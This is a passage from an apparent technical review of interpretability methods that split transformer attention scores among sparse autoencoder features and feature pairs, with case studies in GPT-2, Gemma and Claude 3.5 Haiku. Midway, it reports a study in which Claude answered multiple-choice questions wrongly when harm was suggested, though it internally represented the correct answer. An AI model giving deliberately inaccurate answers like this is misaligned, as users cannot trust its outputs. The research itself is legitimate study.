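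They also ranked all the features by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with average activation. This suggests that activation and sensitivity are nearly unrelated, which is a reason to use their product. It doesn't prove that active features don't matter, because sensitivity is the effect per unit of activation and so corresponds to the dot product in our formula, before the multiplication by $f_i$. The correlation was also measured for the model's answers and may not be the same for attention scores.

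Farrell's dictionary may also have lacked the features that separate the two names. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied another name-mover head in GPT-2 Small on the same kind of sentence. The head's query vectors carry information about both names, and removing either name's information changed the difference between the two names' log-probabilities by about 0.5. But their SAEs reliably found features for names in Mary's role and found few for names in John's role, which is the repeated name.

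The query vectors' components for Mary's role were slightly longer than those for the repeated name. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the components for Mary's role, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. They use the term feature occlusion for cases where larger components keep an SAE from learning features for smaller ones. This limits any deletion test, because we can't delete a feature that the SAE never learned.

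### Rebuilt vector or original vector

Farrell deleted features from rebuilt vectors. Tiwari and colleagues instead subtract the feature from the original vector:

$$x' = x - f_i\,d_i$$

This leaves the reconstruction error in place. Deleting a feature only from the key changes the score by $-c_i$ whether or not we keep the error, provided the query is the same in both cases, because the error adds the same amount before and after the deletion. Only the baseline score differs. Farrell rebuilt both vectors, however, and rebuilding the query can change the contributions themselves, since each one depends on the dot product with the query.

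The choice of baseline matters once we look beyond the score. When Farrell rebuilt the vectors of the GPT-2 Small induction head, the head lost most of its attention to "urs", so deleting a feature from the rebuilt vectors would start from a head that had mostly stopped working. Makelov and colleagues tried editing features in both the original and the rebuilt vectors, and got worse results from the rebuilt ones. In the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, the SAE's normalised squared error was 0.21, which is a large loss of information before any feature is deleted.

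Subtracting from the original is therefore the better default for finding what a score depends on, while rebuilding is better for testing whether a few features are enough. If Farrell had kept both #5992 and the reconstruction error, part of the 0.78 might have come from the error.

### Zero, average or another value

Researchers can delete a feature by setting its activation to zero, by replacing it with its average over some set of texts (mean ablation), or by replacing it with its value from another text (resample ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda call the mean "slightly more principled" than zero because zero has no special meaning for most activations. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts. A feature for "this is English" would therefore survive mean ablation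 over a set of English texts.

If $\bar f_i$ is the average activation, replacing $f_i$ with it changes the score by

$$\Delta s = -\frac{(f_i-\bar f_i)\,(q\cdot d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

The table applies this to the running example, with invented averages. It adds a feature D, which is inactive on this token and whose direction has a dot product of 1.0 with the query.

| | Activation | Average | Score with zero | Score with average |
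|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

C loses its effect because its activation here is its usual one. D gains an effect, so we can no longer skip inactive features. Resampling gives a different score for each text we draw from, but the score is linear when the query is fixed, so those scores average out to the mean-ablation score. The two methods can disagree on quantities that aren't linear, such as attention weights and the model's output. *The Hydra Effect* explains in general terms that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many separate insertions.

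Much of the case against replacing a component with zero comes from experiments on whole attention heads. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement can damage a model by deleting useful information or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that harms the model least.

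They tested this on heads and other components of GPT-2 Small, using Mary-and-John sentences. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their reasoning, the extra damage from the other three methods is all spoofing, so zero ablation greatly exaggerated how much a typical component mattered.

An independent researcher ran into a similar problem while studying SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The researcher trained an SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 and picked the feature that responded most distinctively to repeated sequences, then disabled that layer's heads one at a time to find which one produced it. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which seemed to link the two clearly. But replacing the same output with its average raised the activation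 by 7%.

This is probably because that head never output zero during training. The replacement value didn't always matter this much. When the researcher disabled a different head, another feature fell by about 30% under both methods. The experiment covered only one layer of one model and didn't include resampling.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide a larger-scale counterexample. They set groups of components to zero in five language models on six tasks, then repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Those conclusions are about broad patterns, such as whether the components important for one task also matter for others, and may well hold under a change of method that would overturn a claim about a single head.

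None of these experiments deletes a feature and measures an attention score, and zero is a much less unusual value for an SAE feature than for a head, because a sparse feature is zero on most tokens. Setting the feature to zero is therefore a sensible way to measure what it adds on this token. Replacing it with its average is more useful for finding what makes this token different from others, and for features that are active on nearly every token, where zero is unusual. Researchers should report which value they use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that studies often leave implicit.

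Some researchers set a feature's activation below zero instead of to zero. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make the model gemma-2b-it forget hazardous biology. One feature responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and it was active on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about bats. Setting this feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. The model switched to a wrong answer only when they set the activation to about −18 or lower.

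Setting a feature to a large negative value does more than delete it. In the running example, setting A's activation to −20 would lower the score by 6.0, three times A's contribution, because it adds a vector that the SAE could never produce. The effect may not even depend on the feature's direction. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the decoder directions with random ones in gemma-2b-it, the model lost just as much knowledge, although in a newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, the same change made the method much less effective.

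### One feature or a group

Deleting a group of features changes the score by minus the sum of their contributions, as long as the features are all on one side and nothing renormalises the vector. We can therefore work out the effect of deleting any such group by adding the single-feature results. For example, deleting A and C together raises the score by only 1.0, from 4.4 to 5.4, because their contributions partly cancel.

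This is not true of the attention pattern or the model's output. Suppose a head can attend to two keys, and one scores 10 points higher because two features contribute 5 points each. Deleting either feature leaves a 5-point lead and lowers the attention weight on that key only from nearly 1 to 0.993. Deleting both lowers it to 0.5. Someone who deleted one feature at a time and looked only at the attention weight would conclude that neither mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate, which stays on as long as either input is on. They recommend also running the reverse test, which restores one part at a time to a disrupted model. Farrell's test of #5992 alone resembles the reverse test.

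The researcher who worked on Gemma-2-2B also deleted groups of features, choosing those that responded most distinctively to repeated sequences. The model's accuracy at continuing such sequences started at about 58%:

| Features deleted | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 |

Deleting 50 random features caused a drop of less than 1 point, so the chosen features do matter, but the effect is spread across many of them. The top five account for only about a quarter of the effect of the top 50. With two other SAEs, trained from different random starting points, deleting the top 50 lowered the result by 18.8 and 12.2 points, so the exact numbers depend heavily on the training run.

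This looks very different from the induction head, whose score depended almost entirely on one feature, but the experiments also differ. Farrell used the key vectors of a single head in a tiny model and a prompt that repeats one particular token. The Gemma experiment used a much larger model's residual stream, which many heads read, and averaged over 2,000 sequences with different tokens. A feature like "I follow D" could be decisive whenever "D" comes up and still hardly affect that average.

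Makelov and colleagues found a related effect in the queries of their name-mover head. Their SAEs split one yes-or-no property, which of the two names came first, into ten or more features, each active on a small and mostly separate set of sentences. Deleting one feature would therefore affect few sentences, even if the head used the property in all of them.

Deleting more features doesn't always have a larger effect. Tiwari and colleagues deleted features that ranked highly both for their probe and for the model's answer. Deleting 16 flipped 13% of the answers and deleting 54 flipped 27%, compared with 1% for random features. The effect peaked at around 96 features and then declined, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Results for several group sizes, each compared with a random group of the same size, are therefore much more informative than a result for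 one size.

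## How can a score be divided among pairs of features?

Deleting a key-side feature shows how much it adds to the score for one query vector, but not which part of the query it matched. In an induction head, a large contribution from "the previous token was D" might come from either a query feature for "this token is D" or a constant bias that favours such keys whatever the query token is. To tell these apart, we have to split the query and the key at the same time.

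### The pair formula

Write the residual stream at both tokens as a sum of features, bias and error:

$$x_q = \sum_j g_j e_j + b_{dec} + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{dec} + \varepsilon_k$$

As before, $g_j$ and $e_j$ are the activation and decoder direction of query-side feature $j$, and $f_i$ and $d_i$ are those of key-side feature $i$. If a single SAE covers both tokens, all the directions come from one dictionary. Multiplying out the dot product pairs every component on one side with every component on the other. The term for two features is their pair contribution:

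$$p_{ji} = \frac{g_j\,f_i\,(W_Q e_j)\cdot(W_K d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Each pair's contribution to the score is the product of the two features' activations, which depend on the text, and a term that depends only on the head's weights and, with rotary embeddings, on the distance between the tokens. Liu and Deng call this term the pairwise attention potential. A pair contributes nothing unless both features are active, however large its potential is.

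Each side also has a bias and an error, and each of these forms a term with every feature on the opposite side and with that side's bias and error. If 80 features are active on each token, there are 82 × 82 = 6,724 terms, of which 6,400 are between two features. All 6,724 terms add up to the exact score if we keep the error terms and hold any normalisation fixed.

### Deletions as row and column sums

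The running example had the query vector $(4,0,2,0)$, which we have not yet split. Suppose it consists of two features, with directions already in query space. U has activation 4 and direction $(1,0,0,0)$, and V has activation 2 and direction $(0,0,1,0)$. The pair contributions are:

| | A | B | C | Constant | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2.0 | 3.6 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| V | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
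| Column sum | 2.0 | 4.4 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The pair U and B contributes $4\times2\times0.9/2 = 3.6$. The column sums are the key-side contributions from earlier, and the row sums are the query-side ones. Deleting a feature removes its whole row or column, so deleting U lowers the score by 3.6 and deleting B lowers it by 4.4. Deleting both lowers it by 4.4 rather than 8.0, because their joint 3.6 can only be removed once.

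We can recover any pair contribution from four scores:

$$p_{ji} = s - s_{-j} - s_{-i} + s_{-j,-i}$$

For U and B this gives $4.4 - 0.8 - 0.0 + 0.0 = 3.6$, which is a useful check on code that computes the table directly.

Activations are no better a guide to how much a pair contributes to the score than to how much a single feature does. U and A have the largest product of activations, 40, but they contribute less than U and B, whose product is 8.

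Deleting a feature can also fail to reveal interactions that cancel. Suppose the key also contained a feature E with activation 5 and direction $(1,0,-2,0)$. E would contribute 10 with U and −10 with V, so deleting it would leave the score at 4.4, and it would lie on the flat baseline of a plot like Farrell's. Its entries would be the largest in magnitude in both rows of the table, and it would change the score if the query contained more of U or less of V.

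### Earlier versions in GPT-2 Small

In a 2024 study of name-mover heads, Makelov and colleagues divided attention scores among pairs of features. For this part, they built features from labels instead of training an SAE. Each sentence had three labelled properties: the name that occurs once, the name that is repeated, and which of the two comes first. To get the feature for "the repeated name is John", they averaged the head's vectors over all sentences with that property and subtracted the overall average. They then wrote each query and key as the overall average plus three features, so each attention score splits into only 16 terms.

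They applied this to the head whose SAEs had missed most of the repeated names. Nearly all the interactions were close to zero, except those between matching properties: the repeated name with itself, the single name with itself, and the order of the names with itself. They infer that the head effectively relies on order alone to tell the two names apart, because the matches on names lowered the score for both. In two other name-mover heads, the single name did not lower the score in this way. For scale, they also plotted the interaction between the two averages.

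They also point out that the same method can divide the difference between the scores of two keys, which is the quantity softmax responds to. If $f_i'$ is feature $i$'s activation at the second key, and the model has no rotary embeddings, each pair's share of the difference is

$$\Delta_{ji} = \frac{g_j\,(f_i - f_i')\,(W_Q e_j)\cdot(W_K d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

In the running example, suppose a second key token has the same features, except that B's activation is 0.5 instead of 2. Its score is 1.1, which is 3.3 less than the first token's. The pair U and B accounts for 2.7 of that gap, and the pair V and B accounts for the other 0.6. A and C don't contribute to the gap because they add or subtract the same amount at both tokens.

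In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) divided scores among features that no one had labelled in advance. They trained sparse dictionaries on the outputs of every component that writes to GPT-2 Small's residual stream, so they knew which layer wrote each feature. One of their prompts mentions "WebM" twice, and an induction head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The pairs that contributed most to this score combined a "Web" feature on the query side with a "previous token was Web" feature on the key side. Ge and colleagues traced the key-side features to an earlier attention layer, mainly to a previous-token head.

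Their analysis of the Mary-and-John task may help with the puzzle Farrell left open. When "Mary" came second in the opening phrase, the name-mover heads attended to it through a key-side feature for a name after "and". The same heads relied on a feature for the main person or object in the text when "Mary" came first. They describe this reading as non-rigorous, but it agrees with Makelov and colleagues' finding that a name's place in the sentence affects one of these heads more than the name itself does. A general "first name" feature, like the one Farrell found, is active on both names, so it would not distinguish them.

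### How Anthropic ranks the pairs

A large model has an attention score for every head and every pair of tokens, so anyone explaining its behaviour must first choose which scores to divide. Kamath and colleagues choose them with an attribution graph, a map of how strongly each feature influences later ones. Anthropic's earlier graphs took attention patterns as given. When a model completed a prompt with "Sally", such a graph showed that it had copied the name from an earlier token, but not why it attended there. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had called this gap the core remaining problem in their work on attention. Their example was a multiple-choice question, where nearly all the interesting computation is in choosing which option to attend to.

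Kamath and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer.
2. Choose an influence to explain, from source feature $s$ on one token to target feature $t$ on a later token, one layer up.
3. Compute how much of it each head $h$ carried. This is the head's loading, $a^{(h)} f_s f_t\,(d_t\cdot W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}d_s)$, where $a^{(h)}$ is the attention weight between the two tokens.
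4. For the heads with high loadings, compute every term of the attention score between those tokens.
5. Sort the terms by size, ignoring the sign, and list the query-side and key-side labels next to each other.

Step 1 keeps step 3 manageable. If features were several layers apart, information could pass between them through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers.

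The sorted list is the QK attribution. For the running example, it would begin with U and B (3.6), U and C (−3.0), and U and A (2.0). The two largest interactions mostly cancel, so together they contribute only 0.6 to the total score of 4.4.

### Names of aunts

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that copied the name had high scores because their queries matched both names in general and the names of aunts or uncles in particular.

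To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the 3% to 10% of the model's heads with the highest loadings. They changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where these heads computed their scores, so the heads could still copy everything on that token. Removing the features stopped the induction completely, and the model suggested generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

Kamath and colleagues also looked at the earlier step that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. The first "Sally" attends to the "Aunt" before it, mostly because of "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side. So a head that seems to attend to the previous token is partly matching content. They did not examine the effect of position, which presumably matters when a text contains several titled names.

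With "Aunt Mary Sue", a match on "Mary" and a match on aunts' names both raised the score, and the pair table adds evidence that the two matches are separate. If the head compared just one direction in the query with one direction in the key, each pair's contribution would be a query-side number times a key-side number. If the two matches then contributed 3 and 2, the two cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", would also have to multiply to 6. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms, so the table has a rank of at least 2, which column sums alone could not have shown. They call even this picture a dramatic simplification, because several other kinds of interaction also contributed.

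### Opposites, and checking a statement

For a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the important features were "opposite" on the query side and "adjective" on the key side. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to suggest near-synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

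The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on the "banana" token contributed to both answers. They varied somewhat between the two prompts, but this variation didn't explain why the answers differed. The heads that carried the information differed more clearly. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score in the heads that detect a match and lowered it in the heads that detect a mismatch, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

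Kamath and colleagues then edited the query-side input to both groups of heads, pushing one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up. The match heads attended less to "banana", the mismatch heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No", even with moderate edits. Flipping "No" to "Yes" through the match heads took larger edits. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several match heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so more checks have to succeed for the model to answer "Yes".

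The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a query-side feature for numbers five apart interacted with the feature for "5". This raised the score in the match heads and lowered it in the mismatch heads, and the effects reversed when the prompt contained 6 instead of 5. There was no clear evidence that the model first computed the sum and then compared it with 23.

### Multiple-choice questions

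When asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The heads that retrieved the letter had "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interacted with the query-side bias and with query-side features indicating that the model must now give a multiple-choice answer. The heads therefore seem to have a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, which strengthens when the context calls for one. The answer changed when Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into A or C, which they took as support for this mechanism.

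The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such features aren't the whole explanation, at least in the Llama 3 models. Its author placed the options before the question. A language model can't look ahead, so it can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question. Some models still did almost as well as with the usual order and used nearly the same heads. The author acknowledges that the analysis covered only heads with a large direct effect on the answer, so it could have missed a circuit that works indirectly. The two results are compatible if heads of this kind can use "correct answer" features when they are available and match options to the question in another way when they aren't. The pair contributions for one prompt don't establish how the heads behave on a prompt with a different order.

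Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case where "correct answer" features are active but attention doesn't follow them. They gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

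The score changed instead because a query-side feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted strongly and negatively with key-side features for harmful content. In one of the heads that select answers, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The same refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features, so it didn't cancel them directly. Pushing the refusal feature down restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers made the edit only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

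Editing the key side worked less well. Weakening the "harm detection" feature on the correct option didn't reliably help, although strengthening it on the wrong option brought accuracy back to 81%. If one pair of features were entirely responsible, removing either feature should have had the same effect. The researchers suspect that the model spreads its assessment of harm over more features and layers. They also found that reconstruction errors interacted with the refusal feature in ways they had not worked out.

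Each of these interventions changes a feature on one side, which alters a whole row or column of the table in each edited head. They are good evidence that the named features matter, but weaker evidence about which feature on the other side they interact with. A stricter test would subtract a single pair's contribution from the score before softmax and leave the rest of the row and column unchanged. The case studies also concern particular prompts, and Kamath and colleagues expect that the heads they label play other roles elsewhere.

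### Many small terms and large errors

Pair tables have far more small entries than single-feature lists. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that most query and key features are not completely perpendicular within a head, and treats their interactions as noise. As with single features, these small terms can still add up. If each of 6,400 pairs contributes about 0.05 with a random sign, the total will typically have a magnitude of around 4, nearly as large as the whole score in the running example. Comparing a pair with random pairs in the same head, as Goel and colleagues did, shows whether that pair stands out, but not how much the remaining pairs contribute together. A QK attribution should therefore include the sum of all terms below its cutoff.

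Errors compound when we split both the query and the key. Suppose an SAE rebuilds both in the right directions but at 80% of their true length. Features and biases account for only $0.8\times0.8 = 64\%$ of the score, and the other 36% is in terms that include an error. SAEs tend to shrink what they rebuild because training penalises large activations, and Ge and colleagues fine-tuned their dictionaries to correct for this. An error can also point in an important direction. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not find out how the model computed the "correct answer" features, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

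Normalisation now affects both tokens, so every pair contribution must be divided by $\tau_q\tau_k$, the product of the two recorded standard deviations. As with single features, actually deleting a feature changes one of these standard deviations.

### When the bias carries the score

Some heads attend to certain keys for almost any query. Ge and colleagues found a head in an early layer of GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because a constant bias on the query side interacts with bracket features on the key side. Deleting the query features of such a head one at a time would have little effect on the score, and we might conclude that the method had failed. The pair table has a separate row for the query-side bias, which shows which keys the head favours by default.

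The dictionary partly determines how much of the score ends up in this row. An SAE can represent something present on every token either in its bias or as a feature that is always active. Makelov and colleagues put the entire average query into the bias, so their features measure only departures from the average. Two decompositions can therefore add up to the same score but differ in how much they attribute to biases and how much to features.

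### Do contributions predict the effects of ablation?

Pair contributions are calculated from a single run of the model, without any intervention. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested whether similar contributions predict the effect of cutting part of a model's internal communication. Their method, UNPACK, divides the residual stream among whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs (the layers that process each token separately), rather than among SAE features.

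If a component writes $y_k$ at key token $k$, its strength for a later head and a given query is

$$\mathrm{std}_k\left[\frac{(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K y_k)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right]$$

They used the standard deviation across keys because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. To get one number per component, they added up its strengths over all later heads and query positions. They then subtracted the component's output from the input to all later attention layers, without removing it elsewhere, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They did the same for connections to MLPs, with a different measure of strength. The table gives the average rank correlation, among components in the same layer, between strength and how much worse the model's predictions became.

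| Model | Components tested | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high for a measure that involves no intervention, but they don't directly validate QK attributions. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on predictions, not on attention scores. Cutting the input to an attention layer also changes its queries and values, while the strength is calculated from keys alone. They also picked about five components per layer to span the range of strengths, and these are probably easier to rank than components of similar strength. An SAE feature is a much smaller part of the residual stream than a typical component's output, so its effect on the model may be harder to predict.

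Chen and colleagues also found that contributions mislead in a systematic way. In GPT-2 Small, components in the first layer received high credit on Mary-and-John sentences, although earlier experiments had not identified most of them as important for the task. When the researchers changed the sentences so that no name was repeated, these components kept their high credit, much as a bias would, while the components that the earlier experiments had identified appeared far less often among the contributors, with drops of 30 to 70 percentage points in some layers.

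The same comparison would also work for a list of feature pairs. If a pair contributes just as much when the prompt lacks the relevant property, it may be part of the head's default behaviour. The comparison requires a matched prompt that removes the property and changes little else, and some tasks don't have one. Chen and colleagues had none for a task in which the model completes a year with a later one, so they could not use it to separate default contributions from task-specific ones for that task.

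## What does the gap look like in the heads of a working language model?

The most detailed observations come from HeadVis, a tool Luger and colleagues built for browsing a head's attention patterns over a large set of texts. It also calculates the QK attribution for any pair of tokens. They used it on several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, with ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE.

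### A Zambia feature on the word "a"

One middle-layer head mostly connects place names, along with some names of people and sports teams. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with an attention weight of 0.87, which nothing about the word "a" explains.

The QK attribution shows that the pair that contributed most to the score combined an "Ivory Coast" feature on the query side with a Zambia feature on the key side. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. To find out how a Zambia feature came to be active on "a", Luger and colleagues ranked all the model's heads by how much they attended from "a" to that token. They found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes the same Zambia features at "a", where the later head responds to them.

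They tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other names and measuring the attention weight on "a" again:

| Name in the text | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The head attends least when the name matches the Zambia feature, but most of the fall from 0.87 to 0.08 isn't specific to Zambia. For a weight $a$, the quantity $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ measures how far a key's score is ahead of all the other keys combined. It is 1.9 for Ivory Coast, −1.0 for the median African country and −2.4 for Zambia. The difference between Ivory Coast and the median country therefore accounts for about 2.9 of the 4.3-point fall, and only the remaining 1.4 points separate the median country from Zambia. Luger and colleagues don't explain why Ivory Coast draws so much more attention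 to "a" than most other countries. Deleting the Zambia features from "a" would test their role more directly than changing the country, which alters the whole query.

The case is strong evidence that the visible token can be a poor guide to why a head attends to it. It is weaker evidence that the most active features may not be the ones that matter, because Luger and colleagues don't report how active the Zambia features were compared with the other features on "a". Ranking the features by activation might have found them.

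### A head that reverses similarity

Oddly, the same head seemed not to attend between names that clearly belong together. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known as a Net. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

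To measure the geometry behind this behaviour, they computed the head's query vector for each country in a short neutral phrase and its key vector for each city in another, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. The cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average cosine of +0.17, so the head's projections turn a mild similarity into a strong opposition.

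Subtracting the averages isolates the part of the score that depends on the match. If $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the averages, and $\delta q$ and $\delta k$ are a particular country's and city's departures from them, then

$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\delta k + \delta q\cdot\delta k$$

For a given country, the first two terms are the same for every city. The third raises or lowers a city's score by the same amount for every country. Only the last term depends on whether the city belongs to the country. It is negative if the city does and roughly zero if it doesn't. So it seems that the foreign city gets the highest score because the head lowers the scores of all the others.

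A head can give two tokens a lower score for being similar because it has separate query and key matrices. In the singular value decomposition from earlier, each pair of directions contributes $(x_q\cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot x_k)$ to the score, and $\sigma_r$ is never negative. But if $u_r$ and $v_r$ point in nearly opposite directions, anything the two tokens share along that line lowers the score.

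*The Self-Hating Attention Head*, a forum post about GPT-2 Small, describes a simpler example. In a head in the model's second layer, "red" attends to "green" and "blue" but not to another "red", and "cat" attends to "dog" but not to "cat". The score was highest for tokens whose vectors had a similarity of about 0.95, and lower for identical ones. To explain this, the post averages the matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ with its transpose, which leaves the score of any vector with itself unchanged. That score is then

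$$x^{\top}W_{sym}\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)^2$$

where $p_i$ are the eigenvectors of the averaged matrix and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. A negative eigenvalue makes a token avoid copies of itself, to the extent that its vector lies along that eigenvector. The post reports that 33 of 64 eigenvalues are negative. That count is weak evidence, since about half would be negative in a random matrix too. The better evidence is an intervention. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero, or making them positive, raised the scores between identical tokens while the head kept its preference for related ones.

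Kamath and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the heads that check statements such as "a banana is yellow". The eigenvalues of the combined query-key matrix tend to be positive in the heads that detect a match and negative in those that detect a mismatch.

### Aligning vectors that were nearly unrelated

Projection can also create similarity where there was little before. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to compare the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines. It represents the current count at each token and the line width at the line breaks.

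Gurnee and colleagues trained linear probes for each possible count and each possible width, from 1 to 150. In the residual stream, the cosine between a count probe and a width probe never exceeded about 0.25. When they put the count probes through one head's query matrix and the width probes through its key matrix, the highest cosines rose to nearly 1. Each count aligned best with a width slightly larger than itself, so the head attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such structure.

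The model uses several of these heads, each with a different offset, to estimate how many characters remain. Each head therefore matches the same two representations at a different distance from the end of the line. Comparing the representations in the residual stream alone could not reveal these offsets.

### Different features that a head treats alike

Claude's answer-selection head attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it working in other contexts, including a sentiment-classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers. The key-side features marked some content as relevant, and the query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce such content. The head then copied the content, as an induction head would.

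The features differed from one text to another. For example, the query-side feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key-side feature for sentiment. To see whether the head treats such features alike, Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and searched for other features that landed close to it. The closest ones were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but they also marked relevant content in other contexts.

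Such features are almost interchangeable for the head. Someone looking for a single decisive feature could miss this, because a different feature is decisive in each new text.

A search among millions of features will always find some close neighbours. Among ten million random directions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.6 in a 64-dimensional key space, or a little under 0.5 in a 128-dimensional one. The result is convincing because the neighbours have related meanings, while chance neighbours would have a mixture of meanings. In another head, which links the two halves of years such as 1776, the features that aligned best with a feature for years were also all about years.

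Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head does one general job, but they looked at only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on every text.

### What the attribution itself can miss

The poetry head described earlier attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme, although that line break looks like any other in the poem. Other heads of this kind match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual test for induction heads measures attention only where exactly the same token has occurred before, so it underrates all these heads.

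The attribution for "gleam" identifies the features behind one score, but even a correct attribution may not predict what the head does on other inputs. The head that handles years is an example. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The QK attribution pairs a feature for "776" with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head should work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried all these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated.

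The same head also links the pieces of long words and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Luger and colleagues separated these three jobs by looking at tokens, then checked the separation with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed three clusters. The same analysis of the answer-selection head gave one continuous cloud.

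They warn against treating such plots as proof. Suppose a head's keys vary by 10 units perpendicular to the query and by 1 unit along it. PCA ranks the perpendicular direction higher, but only variation along the query affects the score. Clusters can therefore appear along directions that have no effect on the score, and differences that change the score can be missing from the plot.

Large weights can mislead as well. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, divided attention in the small model Pythia-160M among the pairs of singular directions. To account for competition between keys, they used each key's score minus the average score of the others:

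$$\tilde s_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\neq j}s_i$$

Here $m$ is the number of keys. The largest contributions to this difference often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. A head may depend on a direction it amplifies only weakly if the two tokens' representations have large enough components along it.

### How common is the gap?

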